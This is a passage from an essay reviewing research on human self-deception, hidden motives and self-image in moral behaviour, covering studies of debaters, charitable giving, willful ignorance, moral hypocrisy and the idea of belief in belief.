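Kurzban had in effect answered part of this five years earlier, in an article with Clark Barrett. They argued that a module is defined by its specialised function, and that modules may exchange a great deal of information. On this definition, nothing prevents the mind from putting two beliefs together. But if the homeowner's mental systems can share information, someone who believes in the press secretary has to explain why this one fact, about the house price, does not get through. The explanation has to be that withholding it is useful, which is von Hippel and Trivers's theory again and does not follow from modularity alone. That theory also does not need modules as separate as those Fodor was attacking, since selective forgetting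 in an otherwise unified mind would serve the homeowner just as well.

### Charity in *The Elephant in the Brain*

*The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), by the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson, applies the hidden-motive reading to many institutions, including schools, hospitals, churches and politics. The elephant of the title is the selfishness that people prefer not to notice in themselves. Simler and Hanson take the noble purpose that people profess, work out how someone with that purpose would behave, and look for a less noble purpose that fits actual behaviour better.

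The professed purpose of charity is to help those in need. Someone with only this aim would compare charities and give to whichever did the most good with the money. Most donors don't do this. Simler and Hanson cite a survey that asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. Respondents offered about the same whether the nets would save 2,000 birds, 20,000 or 200,000.

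They argue that giving depends on whether other people can see the gift, whether a friend or colleague is asking, whether the recipients live nearby, whether the donor can picture a particular person in need, and whether a potential mate is around. They conclude that donors are partly advertising themselves. A gift shows that the donor has money to spare and, more importantly, that he or she responds to people in trouble. Researching charities carefully would weaken the second message, because people want friends who will help them without first checking whether a stranger needs the help more. This is close to Hoffman and colleagues' explanation of why people distrust those who calculate.

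A strong effect of visibility is what one would expect if donors want to look good. The survey about birds is weaker evidence, because the question was hypothetical and people are bad at imagining large numbers. Someone who cares about birds may picture a single oil-soaked one and offer the same sum whatever the total. Neglecting to compare charities could be laziness, since people also neglect to compare pension plans, even though comparing them is in their own interest.

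The book also uses "motive" to mean the underlying cause of an act, conscious or not, which blurs the distinction between function and motive. Simler and Hanson do not say that compassion is fake, and they allow that people have several motives at once. But to show that a selfish aim still influences donors, they need evidence that donors adjust their giving according to how it affects their reputation.

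### One person as deceiver and deceived

To deceive a neighbour, the homeowner must know something the neighbour does not. To deceive herself in the same way, she would have to both know and not know that she is there because of the house price. Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception: A paradox revisited*, made this his main objection to von Hippel and Trivers, since nobody can believe something while knowing it to be false.

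One solution is that the mind stores the truth where it can affect behaviour but not conscious thought. Von Hippel and Trivers point to several such divisions. People can have unconscious memories as well as conscious ones, hold attitudes they would not report, and do one thing automatically while trying to do another. The homeowner's worry about her house could then send her to the meeting without coming to mind while she speaks. Divided storage also helps explain how self-deception could be useful, since someone who lost the truth altogether would act on false information. If the homeowner's mind keeps the truth, she can still sell the house in good time when the flats go ahead. However, researchers have to show that the hidden information exists, which is difficult when the person sincerely denies it.

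The other solution does not require hidden knowledge. A person can reach a favourable belief by looking for evidence where it is likely to be favourable, stopping when the answer is pleasant, and questioning only unpleasant answers. In an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, which von Hippel and Trivers cite, students tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency with a paper strip that never changed colour. Some believed that a change meant they were healthy, others that it meant they were ill. Those who wanted to see a change waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test. They did not need to know that they were ill to avoid believing it.

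Bandura accepted the term "self-deception" for cases where people act to keep themselves uninformed, but preferred "self-bias" for merely selective reasoning. In *Reflections on self-deception*, their reply to the commentators, von Hippel and Trivers maintained that favouring welcome information over unwelcome information because of what one wants is enough for self-deception, even if the person does not hold the true and false beliefs together. They distinguish this from an ordinary mistake by looking for signs that the bias depends on a motive. For instance, people who have just reflected on something they value about themselves become more open to evidence against their views. A boost to self-esteem should not have this effect if the bias were a mere slip in reasoning.

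Biased search can explain how the homeowner comes to believe that the pond is full of rare newts, but it is less clear that it can explain her belief about why she came to the meeting. She can avoid reading a survey of the pond, but no such document records her motive. Perhaps she never asks herself whether she would object to flats that raised the value of her house. Even so, the hidden-motive reading requires that the house price still guides her, so some part of her mind has to keep track of it. Biased search removes the paradox about her beliefs, but a selfish aim that is both active and unnoticed also requires some division of the mind.

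### Whether believers persuade better

The first experiment designed to test Trivers's suggestion came forty years after he made it. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes how Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a man called Mark, with a bonus for effectiveness. They asked some participants to make him likeable, others to make him unlikeable, and the rest to give their own impression. Before writing, everyone watched short videos about Mark and could stop at any break. Some participants' videos moved gradually from good deeds, such as returning a wallet, to bad ones, such as punching a friend, while others saw them in the opposite order.

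Participants asked to make Mark likeable stopped sooner when the good deeds came first. They also came to like him more, and other people found their speeches more convincing. The same happened in reverse for those asked to make him unlikeable. The results matched each step Trivers had proposed, from biased search to private belief to persuasion. But the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, and participants who stopped after the good deeds also had a more consistent set of stories to tell. That alone might have improved their speeches, even if they suspected that Mark had a darker side.

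Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) came closer to isolating the effect of belief. Their 688 subjects took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), a later review of such experiments, reports that this prospect raised subjects' private estimates of their chance of a good score by 6 percentage points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Subjects earned more for accurate estimates, so they had a reason not to exaggerate. The 2019 experiment also gave subjects partly random feedback, which made some more confident than others with similar scores. The more confident subjects were then more persuasive.

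This is good evidence that believing in one's own ability helps convince others of it. Belief in one's own goodness may work the same way, but nobody in these experiments was claiming to be good.

### Debaters who came to believe their side

Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether self-persuasion also happens outside the laboratory. They studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The organisers announced each of the 19 motions and assigned sides at random. Debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing research, and filled in a survey just before speaking.

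The survey measured three things. The first was debaters' belief in factual statements that would help one side. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, for example, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without passport checks. The second was confidence in their side's case. Debaters estimated the probability that their side would win most of the debates in *other* rooms, so that pride in their own skill would not affect the answer. The third was how they divided a sum of up to €10 between a neutral charity and one that favoured one side of the motion.

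| | Gap between the sides before the debate | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 0.26 |
| Confidence in the case | 5.9 percentage points | 0.23 |
| Charity allocation | 0.1 of a step on a nine-step scale | 0.05 |

The gap in the charity allocations was too small to distinguish from chance. The three effects averaged about 21% of the size of those in seven earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the laboratory effects may have been larger because researchers chose topics with plenty of room for bias and journals preferred large effects.

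After an hour of debate, the gap in factual beliefs had narrowed to about 5 points and the gap in confidence had widened slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, since those at the online competitions could think of more arguments for the opposite side afterwards than before. In a survey at those competitions on the second day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as just after the debates. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias as others in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence.

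At the online competitions, the researchers also raised the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 for some questions. This made no clear difference to factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, but that could have been chance. This suggests that debaters were not just pretending to believe in their side, since they stuck to their answers even when an accurate one could win them €50.

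The tenfold increase in the prize is a weaker test than it sounds, however, because the error still cost debaters little. Under the scoring rule, reporting *r* for a statement that has probability *p* of being true lowers a debater's chance of winning the prize by (*r* − *p*)² compared with reporting *p*. An error of 7 percentage points lowers the chance by 0.07², or about half a percentage point, which is worth about 2 cents when the prize is €5 and 25 cents when it is €50. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate a higher cost, about €2 for the larger prize, by comparing debaters with adjudicators, who answered the same questions without a side to defend. But adjudicators may have done better partly because they knew more.

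Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores, which fits the idea that believers persuade better. Because sides were assigned at random, strong debaters could not have chosen the sides they agreed with, but debaters may have known more arguments for the side they already believed.

#### From advocacy to moral motives

The debaters came to believe the case they argued, although they had no selfish aim to conceal. Everybody at a debating competition knows that the organisers assigned the sides, so a debater who privately disagrees has nothing to hide and need not fear being punished as a liar. This makes the homeowner's sincerity easier to understand, because spending a few evenings preparing a speech about newts might be enough to produce it. But it also makes biased belief poor evidence of a hidden selfish motive, since people can form such beliefs without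 one.

The charity allocation was the closest the study came to measuring what debaters cared about, and their assigned side hardly affected it. Debaters whose politics matched the motion gave its cause 0.38 of a step more, compared with 0.1 for those who only had to argue for it. For factual beliefs, the assigned side mattered more than politics, with a gap of 7.2 points compared with 4.6. On these figures, 15 minutes of preparation changed what people thought was true more than what they were willing to support. However, the charity question came last and was the most complicated. At the two in-person competitions, where supervision was stricter, the assigned side did shift allocations by 0.28 of a step.

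Some laboratory studies in Schwardmann and colleagues' review are closer to the homeowner's situation, because the participants had money at stake. Chen and Gesche (2017) paid some advisers a commission for recommending a particular investment. The commission made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose that investment for themselves later, although the experiment included only 99 people.

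In 1995, Babcock and colleagues had pairs of participants negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant in a mock lawsuit. Some learned which side they were on before they read the case, and others only afterwards. Learning it beforehand widened the gap between the two sides' views of a fair settlement by about $26,000, though a later replication found effects about half as large. Since the groups differed only in when they learned their side, the bias must have arisen while they read the case. Selfish interest distorted the participants' moral judgement even though they had a financial reason to be accurate.

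Even this does not show that their concern for fairness was a cover. A plaintiff may want a fair settlement but misjudge what is fair because she has paid more attention to the evidence on her side. On the hidden-motive reading, she wants the money and talks about fairness because it helps her get it. An experimenter could test between these explanations by removing the selfish stake after people have formed their views. Suppose the developer guarantees the value of the homeowner's house. If the homeowner then loses interest in the pond, her concern for the newts was probably a cover. If she keeps attending meetings about them, she either cared all along or has come to care.

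### Whether the bias is for other people's benefit

Several commentators on the 2011 article agreed that people hold flattering false beliefs but doubted that they do so to deceive others. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argued that self-deception benefits the individual enough to have evolved even without others to deceive. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, proposed that self-deceivers are signalling to themselves, which they thought would better explain why some people repeat affirmations almost as a ritual without seeming to believe them.

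Von Hippel and Trivers concluded in their reply that none of the commentaries required a major change to the theory. Scientific American gives the usual objections to the view that self-deception evolved because it makes people feel good or try harder. Feeling good does not in itself help anyone survive or reproduce, and if the advantage was greater effort, natural selection could have made people more motivated without also making them wrong about themselves. The second objection is not decisive, because selection works with whatever variations arise, and an inflated opinion of oneself may have been the easiest route to greater effort.

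Von Hippel and other colleagues also tested these explanations against each other by following almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their intelligence or athletic ability did not later have better mental health or do better at school or sport. Those who overrated their athletic ability did become more popular, but overrating their intelligence seems not to have had this effect. The researchers suggest this may be because teenage boys cared more about sport. The study favours the social explanation only for athletic ability.

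The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier raised a different objection in *Self-deception: Adaptation or by-product?* (2011). He attributes the biases to a general tendency to self-enhancement, a habit of reasoning in favour of what one already thinks, and a lack of access to unconscious processes. None of these needs to have evolved to deceive anyone. He also thinks the name "self-deception" is misleading, because no part of the mind is deliberately fooling another.

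The debating study gives Mercier some support. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters persuaded themselves partly by thinking up more arguments for their own side, and they suggest that the debaters then failed to allow for this imbalance. Someone with no talent for deceit could make the same mistake. But the participants who watched the videos of Mark stopped at different points depending on what the experimenters had paid them to argue. A habit of defending one's first impression would not produce that pattern, and von Hippel and Trivers deny that purely cognitive processes can explain biases that change with a person's goals.

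Evidence that self-deception is useful today does not show that it evolved for that use. Van Leeuwen's *Spandrels of Self-Deception* made this kind of argument against an earlier version of Trivers's theory. A spandrel is the roughly triangular space left over when builders set an arch in a rectangular frame. Biologists borrowed the word for traits that arise as by-products of others. Artists have painted on spandrels, but the paintings are not why the spaces exist. Similarly, a bias that arose as a by-product of ordinary reasoning might now help people to persuade.

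Mercier expects the benefits to be temporary. Biased beliefs can make people less able to get their message across, and he argues that lies told in good faith can do more damage to a relationship than deliberate ones. Unlike a deliberate liar, someone who believes the story has no reason to stop before the damage gets worse. He also suspects that overconfidence backfires in the long run. Most of the experiments ended within hours or days, before audiences had much chance to see through the participants. But the schoolboys had two years to see through each other, and those who overrated themselves at sport still gained popularity.

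## Moral behaviour as protection of self-image

Frank argues that moral feelings benefit people by changing how others treat them, and von Hippel and Trivers argue the same about flattering beliefs. But people also tip in restaurants they will never visit again and return money that nobody would have missed. Self-image theories explain such acts by people's wish to think well of themselves, which can motivate them even when nobody else is watching.

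The desire to protect one's self-image can make someone more generous, since acting generously is often the simplest way to see oneself as generous. It can also make them avoid learning that somebody needs their help.

### Learning about oneself from one's own acts

People can need evidence about their own character. Most, for example, could only guess how much of a month's salary they would give up to help a stranger. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that people often have no direct knowledge of their own attitudes and infer them from their behaviour, much as an observer would.

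Another reason is that acts are much easier to remember than the motives behind them, as the economists Bénabou and Tirole point out in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). A man who sent £50 to a hospice last winter remembers the cheque but may not remember whether he felt pity or just wanted the reminder letters to stop.

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec built the first formal model of self-signalling. They divided the value of an act into the value of its consequences and its diagnostic utility, which is the pleasure or discomfort a person feels at what the act reveals about them. When a man donates to a hospice, the consequences include a better-funded hospice and a smaller bank balance. The donation can't make him a caring person, but it gives him welcome evidence that he is one. He may therefore donate even if he would not have done so for the hospice alone.

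A donor may realise that he gave in order to feel generous, and he should then infer less from the gift about how much he cares. Bodner and Prelec allowed for both people who discount their acts in this way and people who take them at face value. Even a donor who discounts his gifts may keep giving, because refusing would still reflect badly on him in his own eyes. He gets little pleasure from the gift and gives to avoid feeling mean.

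Bénabou and Tirole's model covers reputation and self-image together. In slightly simplified notation, a person chooses an amount of good to do, *a*, so as to maximise

*va* + *mya* − *C*(*a*) + *s* E(*v* | *a*, *y*) − *g* E(*m* | *a*, *y*).

Here *v* is how much the person cares about helping, *m* is how much they care about money, *y* is any payment per unit of help, and *C*(*a*) is the cost of helping. The last two terms are about image. E(*v* | *a*, *y*) is the best estimate of how much the person cares about others, given what they did and what they were paid for it, and E(*m* | *a*, *y*) is the same kind of estimate for their greed. The weights *s* and *g* measure how much the person cares about each estimate.

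The same algebra describes reputation if neighbours make the estimates, and self-image if the person makes them later, having forgotten what they felt at the time. An experimenter who wants to know which audience matters therefore has to remove one of them. The formula also contains a term for sincere care, so on this theory someone can help because they care and help a little more because they like to see that they care.

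### Why payment can spoil a good deed

In the model, paying people to help can make them help less. An unusually large contribution is a clear sign of care unless the person is paid for it, in which case it could equally be a sign that they wanted the money.

Suppose that care and greed vary independently in the population, and that greed varies *θ* times as much as care (in standard deviations). Of any contribution above what one would expect from an average person, the share that counts as evidence of care is

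1 / (1 + *θ*²*y*²).

If *θ* is 1, the share is 1 without payment, 1/2 when *y* is 1, and 1/5 when *y* is 2. Payment still attracts people in the ordinary way, so whether the total rises or falls depends on how much they care about image.

In a Swedish experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. The figures are the percentages who agreed.

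| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52 | 28 |
| Payment of about $7 | 30 | 37 |
| Payment, with the option of giving it to charity | 53 | 33 |

The small increase among men could have been chance. Bénabou and Tirole can explain the fall among women by assuming that women place more value on appearing caring, both to others and to themselves. The recovery in the last row fits this explanation, since someone who gives the money away is clearly not donating blood for it. But the experiment did not measure how much anyone cared about their image, or distinguish self-image from image in the eyes of others.

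A Chinese field experiment comes closer to isolating self-image. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), a review of the economic research, describes how Dubé, Luo and Fang texted customers of a mobile phone company offers of cinema tickets. Some offers included a discount, some a donation to charity for each ticket, and some both. The purchases were private. Discounts and donations each raised sales on their own. But when the donation was moderately large, bigger discounts raised sales only up to a point and then reduced them. In a follow-up survey, fewer customers gave "feeling good about myself" as a reason to buy when the discount was larger.

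### Self-image as an asset

In a 2011 paper, Bénabou and Tirole treated beliefs about oneself as something people invest in. A woman who has volunteered for a church for ten years has more to lose by doubting her faith than a newcomer does, so she has more reason to protect it. She can protect it by volunteering more, which makes the belief even more valuable. This process can leave her worse off, with a commitment that grew mainly because it was already large.

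The model also offers an explanation for taboos. For someone who sees himself as a loyal friend, merely working out what he could earn by betraying a friend is a bad sign about his loyalty, whatever he decides. Hoffman and colleagues thought that refusing to calculate wins other people's trust, whereas in this model it protects the person's trust in himself.

Good deeds can also make people more willing to behave worse later, which psychologists call moral licensing. They call the reverse, behaving better after behaving badly, moral cleansing. When Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues had participants divide money with others sixteen times, participants tended to give less after a round in which they had given generously. In China, Hong, Tirole and Zhang (2025) found that people gave more in public when the audience was larger, and then gave less in private.

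The theory could be criticised for explaining too much, since it can account for a volunteer taking on more work, to strengthen her moral identity, or less, because she feels her past good deeds entitle her to. The two predictions are consistent if they apply in different conditions. For example, people might do less when their recent good deeds have reassured them that they are moral, and more when they feel unsure. But a test has to state in advance which condition holds, or either result will seem to confirm the theory.

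### Moral wiggle room

A better test would check whether people behave well when they have to face the consequences of their choice, but badly when they can avoid learning them. Dana, Weber and Kuang designed a simple game to test this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007).

One participant, the chooser, picks between option A, which pays the chooser $6, and option B, which pays $5. The choice also determines how much another participant receives. In the conflict state, A gives the other person $1 and B gives them $5, so the chooser can give up $1 to give the other person $4 more. In the aligned state, the other person's amounts are reversed, so A is better for both.

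When choosers knew that they were in the conflict state, 74% picked the fair option. Other choosers knew only that the two states were equally likely, but they could click a button to find out for free which one applied. Only 56% clicked, and nearly nine in ten of the rest took the $6.

Anyone who thinks it worth $1 to get someone else $4 should click. Many people did not, which suggests that some of those who chose fairly in the first condition did so reluctantly, because they did not want to see themselves refuse.

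#### A worked example

The same preferences can produce both results. In an invented example, a chooser values each dollar the other person receives at 10 cents. She loses 80 cents' worth of self-image if she knowingly takes the $6 at the other person's expense, and 20 cents' worth if she takes it without looking.

| | Own money | Value of the other's money | Loss of self-image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
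| Informed of conflict, picks $5 each | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Informed of conflict, takes $6 | 6.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 5.30 |
| Clicks, then does what is best for her | 5.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Takes $6 without looking | 6.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 6.10 |

The last two rows are averages over the two states. If she clicks, half the time she gives up $1, and half the time she can take the $6 with a clear conscience. She is generous when she has no choice about knowing, because 5.50 is more than 5.30, but she stays ignorant when she can, because 6.10 is more than 6.00.

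More generally, let *k* be the value she puts on the other person's dollar. When informed, she gives if being knowingly selfish would lower her self-image by more than 1 − 4*k*, here 60 cents. She prefers staying ignorant to finding out and giving half the time if ignorance lowers her self-image by less than 0.5 − 2*k*, here 30 cents. Both thresholds reach zero when *k* is 25 cents. If *k* is higher, she always wants to find out, and she gives even without concern for her self-image.

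#### Why ignorance looks better than selfishness

The example assumes that not looking damages the chooser's self-image less than knowingly acting selfishly does. But if generous people always look, not looking is itself a sign of selfishness, and the chooser ought to realise this.

She may simply avoid the thought. In 2017, Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele gave another answer, with a model in which people draw correct conclusions from their own ignorance and still prefer it. They can prefer it because those who don't look are a mixed group. Suppose 100 people face the same image losses as the chooser above. Ten put no value on the other person's money, eighty value each dollar of it at 10 cents, and ten value each dollar at 30 cents, for an average of 11 cents. Only the ten with the highest value look. The average among the other ninety is 8.9 cents, so someone who stays ignorant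 has to lower her estimate of herself by about 2 cents. She would have to lower it by 11 cents if she knowingly took the $6, because only the ten most selfish people would do that.

### How much of the ignorance is about image

The original experiment was small, with 32 choosers who had the option of staying ignorant and 19 who faced the conflict with full information. The experimenters could also have linked choices to people when paying them. Larson and Capra (2009) ran a double-blind version and confirmed the result in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original, with 53% of participants avoiding the information.

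*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% chose to stay ignorant of how their actions affected others. Having that option reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, from about 55% to 39%.

The researchers then asked whether people stayed ignorant to have an excuse. Linh Vu explains the reasoning in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. If people stayed ignorant only because they were distracted or confused, those who clicked to see the information would be no more generous than people who received it without asking. But they were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically. Vu concludes that some of those who did not click were at least partly looking for an excuse.

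We can use these averages to estimate roughly how much the two groups differed. If 60% of people click and 62% of those are generous, while 55% of everyone would be generous when informed, then about 45% of those who stay ignorant would have been generous had they known. People who avoid information therefore seem somewhat less generous than those who seek it, but far from uniformly selfish. This assumes that clicking does not itself make people more generous, which it might, since someone who has just asked how a choice affects another person may feel foolish ignoring the answer.

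Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the image explanation more directly, with 6,421 participants. In their control condition, the $6 or $5 went to a third person instead of the chooser. The choice and the button were otherwise the same. A chooser with nothing to gain can't reveal herself as selfish, so she needs no excuse, but she can be just as inattentive or confused as a chooser in the ordinary game.

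In the ordinary game, between 62% and 73% of participants avoided the information. Fewer did so in the control condition, but many still did. Exley and Kessler estimate that image concerns account for about 19% to 34% of the avoidance. If 70% avoided the information in the ordinary game and 50% in the control, for example, image concerns would account for 20/70, or 29%.

This is strong evidence that researchers had overestimated the role of image. The control condition may make that role look too small, since some people may skip the information because they find a choice between two strangers boring or feel that it is none of their business. But even after generously allowing for this, a good deal of avoidance would still have little to do with self-image.

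Inertia may explain part of the rest. Grossman found in 2014 that fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to learn the payoffs, and that hardly anyone did when they would learn them unless they chose not to. Bénabou and Henkel think these results fit the image theory, because it is harder to feel altruistic after explicitly refusing to know, but the results fit laziness equally well.

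Some people will pay to stay ignorant, which laziness can't easily explain. Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech gave participants a closed envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to charity or nothing. Participants chose whether to open it, and then whether to donate its contents or take about $2.50 for themselves. Slightly under half left it closed when opening it was free, and about 30% still did when that meant giving up 10 cents. Someone who planned to take the money anyway would have done better to open the envelope, collect the 10 cents and ignore what was inside. But about 70% left it closed when opening it cost 10 cents, so many people also placed very little value on knowing.

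No theory yet explains well how the setting affects willful ignorance. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, conclude that researchers have found the effect with many methods over nearly two decades, but that its size varies between and within studies. In one simulated market, buyers did not avoid information about the harm their purchases did when it was free, but avoided it when it cost two cents.

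People can also stop looking for information partway through. Heese and Chen (2025) let participants collect information about whether a profitable choice would harm someone else. Participants stopped sooner when what they had learned so far suggested that it would not. The people who watched the videos of Mark behaved similarly, but the participants in this study did not have to persuade anyone.

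### The coin that favoured its owner

Avoiding information is one way to be selfish without feeling selfish. Another is to adopt a fair procedure and then not follow it. Daniel Batson, a psychologist better known for empathy experiments that support the genuine-concern view, called this moral hypocrisy, meaning a wish to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires.

Batson and colleagues (1997), in *In a Very Different Voice*, asked each participant to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another participant. Correct answers in one task earned tickets for a prize draw, while the other task was dull and earned nothing. The other participant would believe that the assignment was due to chance. In the first experiment, 16 of 20 people gave themselves the better task, although few of them thought this was the most moral choice.

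In the next experiment, the instructions added that most people think it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin. The experimenters provided a coin and left each participant alone. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would produce nine or more wins in ten flips only about 1% of the time. Participants who flipped the coin also rated their way of deciding as more moral than the other participants rated theirs.

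Participants who flipped a coin to decide who got the better task might have cheated by flipping again after a bad result, or by deciding afterwards what heads meant. A later study by Batson and colleagues (1999) labelled the sides of the coin, and participants still favoured themselves. In another experiment, some participants sat facing a mirror, and half of those who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task, as expected by chance. Since the mirror added no observer, this suggests that the participants' view of themselves mattered.

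These experiments were small, and the mirror result depends on a few coin flips. More evidence would help, though Armin Falk reported a similar result in 2021. His participants could earn money by letting another person receive a painful but harmless electric shock. They were less likely to accept when they could see themselves in a mirror or on live video.

Batson himself took seriously a more charitable reading of the coin flips. The participants may have wanted to be fair when they picked up the coin, then found the dull task harder to accept once it was about to become theirs. That would be weakness rather than hypocrisy. Hypocrisy more easily explains why those who cheated still rated their conduct so highly, though embarrassment in front of the experimenter could also explain this.

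### Doubts about research on dishonesty

The best-known claim about self-image and cheating has held up poorly. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In one experiment, students tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. They then solved number puzzles for money, and some could exaggerate their scores. Among those who could, the Commandments group claimed an average of 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than the books group. The researchers inferred that the moral reminder had made it harder for students to cheat and still feel honest.

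Ten years later, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) organised a replication in 25 laboratories. In the main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 participants, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 *more* solved puzzles. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so the reminder had no clear effect, and certainly none like the original.

In 2012, researchers made the related claim that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. In 2020, they reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after the blog Data Colada presented evidence that the data from its field experiment with an insurance company were fabricated.

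This removes evidence that many writers relied on, and is a reason to give more weight to large experiments such as Exley and Kessler's than to striking results from a single laboratory. It does not refute the theory that self-image limits cheating, because the reminder may have been too weak to affect anybody's self-image.

There is much stronger evidence that people lie less than they profitably could. In an experiment by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, participants rolled a die in private and reported the number. Higher numbers earned more, except that a six earned nothing. The experimenters couldn't identify individual liars, but they could compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce. They estimated that 39% of participants were honest and only 22% lied to get the highest payment. In 90 such experiments across 47 countries, participants gave up 38% of the maximum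 payment on average, according to a meta-analysis that Bénabou and Henkel cite.

### Self-image or principle

Bénabou and Henkel interpret private honesty as evidence of self-image concerns, since lying would threaten a person's view of themselves as honest. A defender of the genuine-concern view can reply that many people object to lying itself. These people would feel worse about themselves after a lie, but only because they think lying is wrong, and avoiding that feeling need not be their reason for being honest.

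The same dispute arises over people who turn down money to avoid a symbolic act. In one German study, students could trigger a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer by anonymously clicking a statement that they supported the destruction of the environment. Although they understood the click would have no other effect, 40% refused. If they refused in order to protect their self-image, that concern kept them from helping sick children. But they may have refused because the statement was false, or because they thought some things are wrong to say even for a good cause.

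In one experiment, between a quarter and a third of participants, all Pakistani men, gave up a bonus worth about a fifth of a day's wages rather than anonymously tick a box to thank the United States government. Fewer refused when their answers were public, so the refusals were not attempts to impress other people. But this does not show whether the men cared about their political self-image or about the politics.

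Researchers can separate concern for self-image from concern for doing right by changing what people can learn about themselves from an act without changing whether it is right. On the self-signalling model, a gift should be more attractive if the donor will remember it better. Joël van der Weele and Ferdinand von Siemens tested this by giving participants a bracelet after they had decided how much to donate. Some would receive a bonus only if they returned two weeks later with the bracelet intact, which gave them a reason to keep it and presumably be reminded of their decision. They gave no more than the others. Grossman found in 2015 that a one-in-three chance that their choice would count made people only slightly more generous, although it lowered the expected cost of impressing themselves, and the difference was not statistically significant.

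Other attempts have been more successful. In a field experiment on unpaid utility bills, Tonke (2025) told some customers that paying was what a responsible citizen does. They came to see themselves as more responsible and paid more than other customers during the three months of messages and in the eight months afterwards. A neutral reminder did not change how people saw themselves. The result fits the theory, but the message may also have persuaded some customers that they had a duty to pay, and someone who pays out of duty will also see themselves as a responsible citizen.

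## Belief in belief and professed moral conviction

Participants in the self-image experiments mostly behaved as if their moral views mattered to them, if only because they avoided situations where those views would cost them money. But people also profess moral views that seem to have hardly any effect on what they do. These people need not be lying or hiding a selfish aim. Some may think that a good person would hold the view, and mistake that thought for holding the view themselves.

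### The dragon in the garage

Dennett wrote about belief in belief in *Breaking the Spell* (2006), a book about religion. Some doctrines are hard to believe, or even to understand, but it is much easier to believe that one ought to believe them. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the idea with a parable from the astronomer Carl Sagan, in an essay that is the basis of the LessWrong Wiki's definition.

A man claims to have a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. They offer to listen for it, but he says it makes no sound. They suggest measuring the carbon dioxide in the air, and he says it doesn't breathe. Finally, they propose throwing flour into the air to reveal the dragon's outline, and he replies at once that flour passes through it.

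Sagan's point was that people defending bad hypotheses have to keep making excuses to avoid refutation. Yudkowsky was more interested in what the ready excuses reveal. The man who claims to have a dragon in his garage must expect to find an ordinary garage, because he knows which results he will have to explain away. If he expected a dragon, he would be curious about the result of the flour test.

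In a 2007 interview copied in a blog's *Quote of the Day* (2008), Dennett considers a belief in God from which nothing follows beyond what would follow from thinking it good to believe in God. He says religion of that kind has been "laundered of content".

Yudkowsky thinks Dennett makes the psychology too simple. The man with the dragon can't tell himself that he ought to believe in it but doesn't, because he admires belief and would have to admit that he falls short. So he also believes that he believes. He doesn't have to put any of this into words. He may just flinch from the thought of an empty garage, perhaps because he sees himself as the dragon's discoverer. In that case he is protecting his self-image, much like the church volunteer who avoids doubting her faith.

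Belief in belief is easy to misdiagnose from a conversation. In *Belief in Self-Deception*, Yudkowsky describes a woman who told him, "I believe that people are nicer than they really are." He asked whether people's behaviour kept surprising her, and she hesitated. He concluded that she expected people to behave just as they do, and that she had tried to deceive herself, failed, and not noticed. A reader replied that she may only have meant that she felt warmly towards people, as if they were nicer. Yudkowsky answered that she had told him that thinking people are nicer than they are makes you happier, but the reader thought this was also consistent with her only feeling warmly towards them.

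### A moral version

Consider a solicitor who says that distant strangers matter as much as neighbours. He thinks all decent people believe this and is a little shocked by anyone who denies it. After a fire in his street, he gives £200 to the family and worries about them for days. When he reads that a flood abroad has left thousands homeless, he turns the page. He has never set money aside for such appeals and doesn't feel guilty about it. If a friend mentions the flood, he says that corrupt officials steal the aid. If she names a charity with good accounts, he says that governments ought to pay, though he hasn't looked into either question.

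Dennett distinguishes between believing a claim and believing that it is good to believe it. A man who says that strangers matter as much as neighbours may hold either belief, and his dinner conversation and bank statement would be the same in both cases.

But ready excuses don't settle the matter, because people who sincerely hold a view also make excuses when they fail to live up to it. Other signs would help tell the possibilities apart.

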